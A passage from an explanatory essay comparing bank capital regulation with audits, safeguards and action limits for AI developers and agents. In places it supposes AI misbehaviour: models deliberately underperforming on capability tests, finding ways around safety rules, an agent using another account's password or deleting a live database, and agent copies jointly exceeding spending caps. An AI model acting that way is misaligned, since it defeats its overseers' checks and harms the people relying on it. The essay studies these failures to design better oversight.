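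New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Such an audit will cover the risk estimate only if the auditor is asked to check more than the developer's compliance with its framework.

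Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) explains that signatories must choose who assesses whether their risk management is adequate, and must report the results to the board or a similar body. The assessor can be an employee. The code also asks for independent outside evaluators to test models, with some exemptions, so an outsider may check part of the evidence behind a risk estimate without checking the estimate itself.

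| Rule | Outside check | Does an outsider have to check the risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | No, but misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No annual audit | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Only if the audit goes beyond compliance with the framework |
| EU code of practice | Outside tests of models, with exemptions | No, but outsiders test some of the evidence |

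### Access, payment and liability

Gomez and colleagues divide what an auditor might examine into three layers: the model, the systems around it and the way the company makes decisions. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence about its abilities, but this evidence goes out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three releases.

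Tests of a model also can't show whether the company has switched its safeguards on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August risk report disclosed that the filters had been off for about 11 months of exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given in February. An auditor who tested the filters would have learned how well they worked, but would have had to check the company's live systems to learn that they were off.

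An auditor needs confidential information to do such checks, and everyone who has it could leak it. One solution is a secure room where auditors can inspect the most sensitive files but can't copy them. Another is an internal audit team led by an executive who reports to the board, with outside specialists for the technical work. Internal auditors can see more than outsiders, but their careers depend on the company, so a director or regulator would want an outsider to check some of their work.

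Payment is another threat to independence. The banks that paid the rating agencies could take their business elsewhere if they didn't like a rating. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor would have the same power. An unpaid reviewer such as METR still depends on the developer for access. METR criticised the February report anyway, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards, but a developer that disliked a review could refuse the next one.

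Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories then cut their pollution.

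AI regulators could fairly easily copy the random assignment and the central fund, perhaps by charging every large developer a fee to pay for the fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions again the next day, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. A second team could still repeat the developer's tests and calculations.

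Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but it may come late. Standard & Poor's did not settle US claims over its mortgage ratings until 2015, when it agreed to pay $1.375 billion. An auditor liable for all the damage from a catastrophe might refuse the work or hedge its report until it was useless to readers, and it would go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone. A more practical rule would make auditors liable for careless or dishonest work, such as claiming to have run a test they never ran, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

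### Another AI model as the validator

Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer can read every page and repeat every calculation in a few hours, so it could catch arithmetic errors and missing survey answers. But a developer's own model is poorly suited to be an independent validator, because it may share blind spots with the model under review and the developer controls its training and instructions.

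A model from another company is more independent, though perhaps not by much, since Kaddour and colleagues found that models from three companies shared many errors. In the earlier example, if a validator catches 60% of flawed models, a model that passes has a 4.3% chance of being flawed. A second validator who independently catches 60% would reduce this to 1.7%. If the second validator catches only the flaws that the first one does, the chance stays at 4.3%.

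A developer can estimate how many flaws two reviewers have missed by counting how many both found. Suppose a human reviewer finds 12 flaws in a risk report and an AI model finds ten, and six are on both lists. The human found six of the ten flaws that the model found, or 60%. If the two worked independently, the human probably found about 60% of all the flaws, so the total would be about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. But if both tend to notice the same kinds of flaw, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

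A better test is to plant known errors in a copy of the report and count how many the AI reviewer finds. The errors should include missing risks as well as wrong numbers, because omissions are harder to notice. Even a reviewer that finds every planted error can't provide effective challenge alone, because someone with authority has to be ready to delay a release over its objections.

### What an auditor of a self-estimate needs

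Auditors can use the same list for an agent's estimate of its own chance of causing harm and for a developer's risk report, although an audit of a single agent would be much smaller.

| What the auditor needs to see | What the auditor should test |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, including the harm, the period or number of tasks, and the probability | Ask two people to apply the definition to past incidents, and see whether they agree |
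| A list of the agent's tools, permissions and copies, including models in internal use only | Compare the list with access records to find risks that the estimate leaves out |
| The data, assumptions and calculation | Repeat the calculation, then change one assumption at a time to find those that could overturn the conclusion |
| The log of past estimates, outcomes and near misses | Count the failures again, treating missing outcomes first as successes and then as failures |
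| Earlier drafts and any estimates that the developer rejected | Check whether the developer chose the lowest figure, and whether figures tend to fall just below a threshold |
| The guardrails, monitors and backups in live use | Confirm that they are on, and introduce harmless faults to see whether they respond |
| Records of the agent's behavior in tests and in real use | Compare its actions and stated risks on equally dangerous tasks |
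| Employees who can speak without their managers present | Ask them the questions that the company has already answered in writing |
| The public and private versions of the report | Judge whether a reader of the public version would reach a different conclusion |
| The findings of earlier reviews | Check what the developer changed, and whether the changes worked |

The auditor also needs the right to publish a disagreement and to name anything on this list that the developer refused to provide.

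## Limits and margins that do not rely on the estimate

A bank's risk estimate can pass an audit and still be wrong, so regulators also set limits that apply regardless of what the bank's model calculates. AI developers can restrict agents in a similar way, but many of those limits have to prevent harm, whereas a bank's capital mainly covers losses after they happen.

### Three times VaR

The 1996 capital formula multiplied a bank's average ten-day VaR by three. The Basel Committee wanted the multiplier to allow for extreme price movements, sudden changes in volatility, trades during the day, exceptional events and simplified methods of valuing options. It also wanted the capital to cover losses that build up over much longer than ten days. According to GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, some banks already scaled their VaR up to a full year for their own planning, which gives about five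 times the ten-day figure.

That December, the Basel Committee (1996) confirmed the factor after estimates for several major banks' real portfolios showed that capital requirements would still generally be lower under the models than under the standard formula.

A mathematical argument also supports a number close to three. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of outcomes can lie k or more standard deviations from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, at most half of these are losses, so the 99% VaR can't be more than 7.07 standard deviations. A bank that uses the normal curve will put it at 2.33 standard deviations, which is too low by a factor of at most 3.03. *The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) reports that Stahl used this inequality in 1997 to justify a factor between 3 and 4.

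They still thought the factor was too high, because analysts know more about market returns than Chebyshev's inequality assumes. They tested VaR methods on 500 random portfolios of US shares over 1,000 days, a period in which losses should exceed a 99.95% VaR 0.5 times on average. Losses exceeded the VaR an average of 3.55 times when it was estimated with a normal curve and 0.59 times with extreme value theory. A bank that adopted extreme value theory still could not get a factor below three. They proposed a lower fixed factor and larger penalties for models that do badly in backtests.

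The current Basel standard uses a factor of 1.5, which poor backtests can raise to 2. The factor applies to expected shortfall in a period of market stress. That figure is usually much higher than an ordinary VaR, so the lower factor doesn't necessarily mean less capital.

A multiplier can make up for a VaR that is somewhat too low, but not for a risk that the bank has left out. UBS treated its super senior tranches as adding nothing to VaR, so multiplying VaR by three still allowed nothing for them.

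### Floors, leverage ratios and ceilings

Regulators use risk weights to set capital requirements for most assets. If a bond has a risk weight of 20%, a bank counts $100 million of it as $20 million, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of its total risk-weighted assets. Large banks may calculate many of these weights with their own models.

A floor limits how much capital a bank can save by using a model. The 1996 Basel rules had a floor for the risk that a single security moves differently from the market, because many banks' models left out defaults. Banks that modelled this risk had to hold at least half the capital that the standard formula required. Under the latest rules, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard formulas.

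The leverage ratio requires a bank to hold capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, which are mostly its assets. It does not use risk weights, so government bonds count as much as risky loans.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, and the standard formula gives it $60 billion of risk-weighted assets. A cautious model might give $50 billion and an optimistic one $30 billion. If the bank instead held mostly government bonds and AAA securities, the standard formula might give $20 billion and the bank's model $10 billion. The table shows the capital each rule would require, without the extra buffers in the real rules.

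| The bank's situation | Its own model | Floor | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed loans, cautious model | **$4.0 billion** | $3.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Mixed loans, optimistic model | $2.4 billion | **$3.5 billion** | $3.0 billion |
| Mostly bonds with low risk weights | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | **$3.0 billion** |

Only the highest figure in each row matters. The floor protects against an optimistic model, but it relies on the standard weights, which can also be too low. The leverage ratio protects against both errors, but only up to 3% of exposure. It would have required $1.5 billion of capital for UBS's $50 billion of super senior tranches, on which the bank lost $21.7 billion.

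A ceiling on the size of a position would have helped more. If UBS had limited itself to $5 billion of these tranches and lost the same share of their value, it would have lost about $2.2 billion. Basel rules limit a bank's exposure to a single borrower, generally to 25% of its core capital. That limit might not have stopped UBS, because its tranches came from many separate pools of debt. For a ceiling to cover them all, someone has to decide to count them as one position, and a bank that trusts AAA ratings may see no reason to do so.

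### Do simple ratios work better?

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, compared about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Their risk-weighted capital ratios before the crisis did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, which was statistically significant.

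Among 8,500 mostly small US banks, the result was reversed. Risk-weighted ratios helped predict which 442 would fail, while the leverage ratio was not statistically significant. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for banks with simple businesses. But US banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, so some may have bought riskier assets to earn more from the same capital. If so, the leverage ratio may predict failure best where regulators don't yet enforce it.

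A simple rule can also do better because it requires estimating fewer numbers. In one simulation, Haldane and Madouros generated share returns from a known GARCH process and forecast their volatility. With less than about two years of data, a simpler model beat the GARCH model that had generated the returns. The GARCH model needed more than 400 years of data to do better. This is consistent with the good results that O'Brien and Szerszen got from GARCH, because they fitted a small model to each bank's total trading results instead of estimating many separate risks.

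Haldane and Madouros would remove banks' own models from capital rules altogether. By contrast, The Clearing House, an association of large banks, complains in American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change* that the leverage ratio treats central bank deposits as being as risky as loans to heavily indebted companies.

The bank in the last row of the table could swap $25 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero for company loans with a weight of 100%. Its model's capital requirement would rise to $2.8 billion and the floor to $2.6 billion. Both would still be below the $3 billion that the leverage ratio already requires, so the bank could take much more risk without adding capital.

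Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, find in a theoretical model that a leverage ratio encourages banks to take more risk, but that the extra capital should more than offset this. *Leverage ratio, risk-based capital requirements, and risk-taking in the United Kingdom* compares British banks that had to meet the ratio with similar banks that did not, and finds no increase in asset risk among those that did. The evidence favours keeping a leverage ratio alongside risk weights, so that each can limit the damage when the other fails.

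Regulators can also weaken or delay simple limits. The European Union (2024) included its floor on modelled capital requirements in a wider review of its banking rules. US regulators replaced their 2023 capital proposal in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version had no deadline. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) write in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that this will make it hard for banks' risk teams to get the resources to prepare.

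### Harm that money can't repair

Capital is useful because a bank's losses are in money. An AI developer could set aside money or buy insurance to compensate customers whose records its agent deletes, but no reserve could bring back people killed by a pandemic that an AI system helped to cause. A central bank can also lend to banks that run short of cash in a financial crisis, but nobody could do anything comparable after such a pandemic.

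A bank has less reason to take a risk when its shareholders have to put more of their own money behind it, so capital can help prevent losses as well as absorb them. Insurance premiums could similarly discourage an AI developer from taking risks if insurers charged more for dangerous uses. But premiums depend on an insurer's risk estimate, so limits that work without one are still needed.

Multiplying an agent's probability estimate by three would achieve little. If a guardrail blocks actions with an estimated risk above 1 in 10,000, tripling every estimate is the same as lowering the threshold to 1 in 30,000. The agent that mistook a live database for a test copy underestimated its risk by a factor of 10,000, far more than tripling would correct.

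If a bank knows the standard deviation of its losses, Chebyshev's inequality limits how far it can underestimate the size of its 99% loss. There is no similar limit on how far an agent can underestimate the chance of a disaster, so a developer can protect people more reliably by limiting how much damage the agent can do.

### Limits on what an agent can do

The most reliable limits are ones that ordinary software can apply without asking the agent how risky an action is. The table gives examples for the agent that works with a company's customer records.

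| Limit | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent's account can't delete backups | The agent finds the password to another account |
| Spending cap | The agent can spend $500 a day | A thousand copies of the agent spend $500,000 |
| Human approval | A person must confirm every deletion | The reviewer stops reading the requests carefully |
| Delay | The company can recover deleted records for 30 days | Nobody notices the mistake in time |

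The wording of a limit can leave the agent to decide when the limit applies. Suppose the company requires approval before the agent deletes a live database. If the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, it will not ask. The rule works only if it covers every database, or if software other than the agent checks which databases are live. A rule that requires approval for "irreversible actions" has the same weakness if the agent decides which actions are irreversible.

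Limits also have to cover the combined effect of actions by the agent and its copies. A $500 cap on each purchase won't stop an agent from making a hundred purchases, so the company also needs a cap on the total. This is much like limiting a bank's total exposure to a group of connected borrowers instead of its exposure to each one.

For a whole model, a developer can use a capability threshold. For example, if tests show that a model can give someone real help in making a biological weapon, the developer adds stronger safeguards without first estimating how likely anyone is to try. The developer can test for this ability before any harm occurs, but may never be able to check a one-in-a-million estimate of catastrophe.

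A capability threshold still needs a good measurement. Testers may not find the best way to bring out an ability, or a model may deliberately do badly. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also point out that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the risk itself depends on who uses the model and what else they need to do harm. A threshold can therefore lead to expensive safeguards for a model that few people could misuse, or miss a weaker model that millions use carelessly.

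### Guarantees from other industries

Touzet and colleagues compare how five industries combine probability estimates with deterministic tests, which require a system to survive a specified failure however unlikely it is. In aviation, a manufacturer has to show that an aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off. Nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand specified severe accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, and the plant's engineers also estimate the probabilities of thousands of other accident sequences.

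The US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers have to provide measurements or tests that show the submarine meets the requirements. They may still use probabilities to study the risks of new technology, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI regulation should combine both methods too, and that for some harms the probability "must" be zero. They acknowledge that developers can't yet guarantee this. An advanced model can do too many things for anyone to list every serious accident in advance, it may find ways around a safety rule, and developers can't safely cause a loss of control to study it. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

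But a proof would not make the probability zero, because it could rest on a false assumption. The aviation test, too, shows only that the aircraft can survive one particular failure. Developers can already use the method more modestly, by testing the software around a model. They can't prove that an agent will never try to delete the backups, but they can check that its account lacks permission to delete them and see what happens when they order it to try.

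### Belief and plausibility

A cautious limit can also reflect how little someone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends two measures besides probability. Belief measures the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

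If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides could also have stars. A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

Lohn uses this to explain why experts disagree about AI. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would have strong evidence against a catastrophe and a plausibility of about 50%, while the concerned group would have almost no evidence either way and a plausibility of 99.85%. Nobody asked the groups for these figures, so this is only a possible explanation. Lohn suggests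 asking experts to rate the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it separately.

The same questions could help with the customer database. Suppose a label identifies it as a test copy, and such labels are reliable 80% of the time and give no information otherwise. The agent has no evidence that the database is live, but the plausibility that it is live is 20%. If an access log also points to a test copy and is reliable 75% of the time, the plausibility falls to 20% × 25%, or 5%. But if the log copied the label, it adds no evidence and the plausibility stays at 20%. If the agent had to report both the evidence that the database is live and the plausibility that it is, its user could see how much depends on a label nobody has checked.

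A guardrail that blocked every action with a high plausibility of harm would block most unfamiliar actions, because plausibility is higher when less is known. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has a similar problem when it keeps too many theories. Lohn also acknowledges that experts may find belief and plausibility as hard to judge as probability, and that different ways of combining their answers can give very different results. Suppose one expert assigns 15% of their belief to a catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. One standard method gives a combined plausibility of 4.2%, while another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives 32%. A regulator who set a limit on plausibility would first have to choose how to combine the experts' answers.

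### Safety buffers for AI developers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the idea of bank capital to the AI systems that companies use internally. In place of money, a developer with a riskier system would have to accept stricter controls, such as fewer tools for the system, a slower rollout or more outside testing. The first of three measures estimates how much damage a model could do:

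effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Mehta's example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 calculations. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, and multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the true values could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The regulator uses these higher values, so a company that hides information faces tighter limits. In this example the result rises to 6.4 × 10^25, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier.

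The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who work for the company or have little access to the model. The agent's 1,680 hours count as 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent falls short on this too. The company then can't give the agent more users or tools. It must also suspend the agent's ability to change software that other systems use until an independent audit is complete.

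Mehta expects developers to try to game these measures, as banks did with risk weights. The proposed remedies include outside audits and standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, with the tables modelled on the Basel floor. Companies would also have to publish their own scores next to the standard ones, so that others could see any large gap.

Some weaknesses would remain. In Mehta's example, the company's own testers get 30% credit for each hour, so the company could reach the minimum with about 1,370 more hours of internal testing, even if its staff found nothing new. Mehta suggests giving less credit for repeated tests. The relative scales are a bigger problem. If other companies built agents twice as autonomous, this agent's autonomy score would halve and its cautious total would fall to 3.2 × 10^25. Unless the regulator also lowered the threshold, the agent would leave the strictest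 tier without becoming any safer.

Mehta acknowledges that an auditor can't check "AI capital" against a balance sheet, and that AI can change within weeks while regulators need time to decide. The measures could also give false assurance by looking more exact than they are. Mehta proposes testing them in exercises first and then adjusting them. For now, all the weights and thresholds are illustrative, so the proposal is most useful for the kinds of limits it suggests. For example, a ban on giving an agent new tools restricts the agent in the same way whether or not the agent's score is right, although the score determines when the ban applies.

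### The cost of blocking useful actions

Every limit will sometimes stop an agent from doing something useful. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour, spends five minutes on each request, and catches 90% of harmful actions. Each review costs $5, so if a mistake would cost $1 million, review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 180,000. If a mistake would cost only $100, the chance must be above 1 in 18. A company can therefore often use the size of the possible loss and a very rough estimate of its probability to decide which actions need approval.

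The calculation leaves out delays and the effect of too many requests. At 200 requests a day, reviewing would take almost 17 hours, a full day's work for two people. The reviewers might start approving requests without reading them, and the company would then have the delay without much protection. Mehta also warns that strict rules can lead people to hide their work. For example, an employee who is tired of waiting might give the agent their own password, which would remove the limit.

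A crude limit can also change how an agent works, much as a leverage ratio can push a bank towards riskier assets. If the agent can run only ten commands an hour, it might put a hundred changes into one command, which is harder to review and undo. So the company should limit the number of records each command can change as well as the number of commands.

The company can often make an action reversible instead of blocking it. If the agent moves old records to storage where it can't delete them, the company pays for some extra disk space but can undo a mistake. This doesn't work for every kind of harm, since nobody can take back records that an agent has sent to strangers.

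Waiting for approval can be dangerous too. Suppose the agent notices at three in the morning that an intruder is copying customer records from a server. Cutting the server's connection is easy to undo, so the company can let the agent do that immediately and tell a person afterwards. Wiping the server to remove the intruder would also destroy the evidence, so the agent should wait for a person to approve that.
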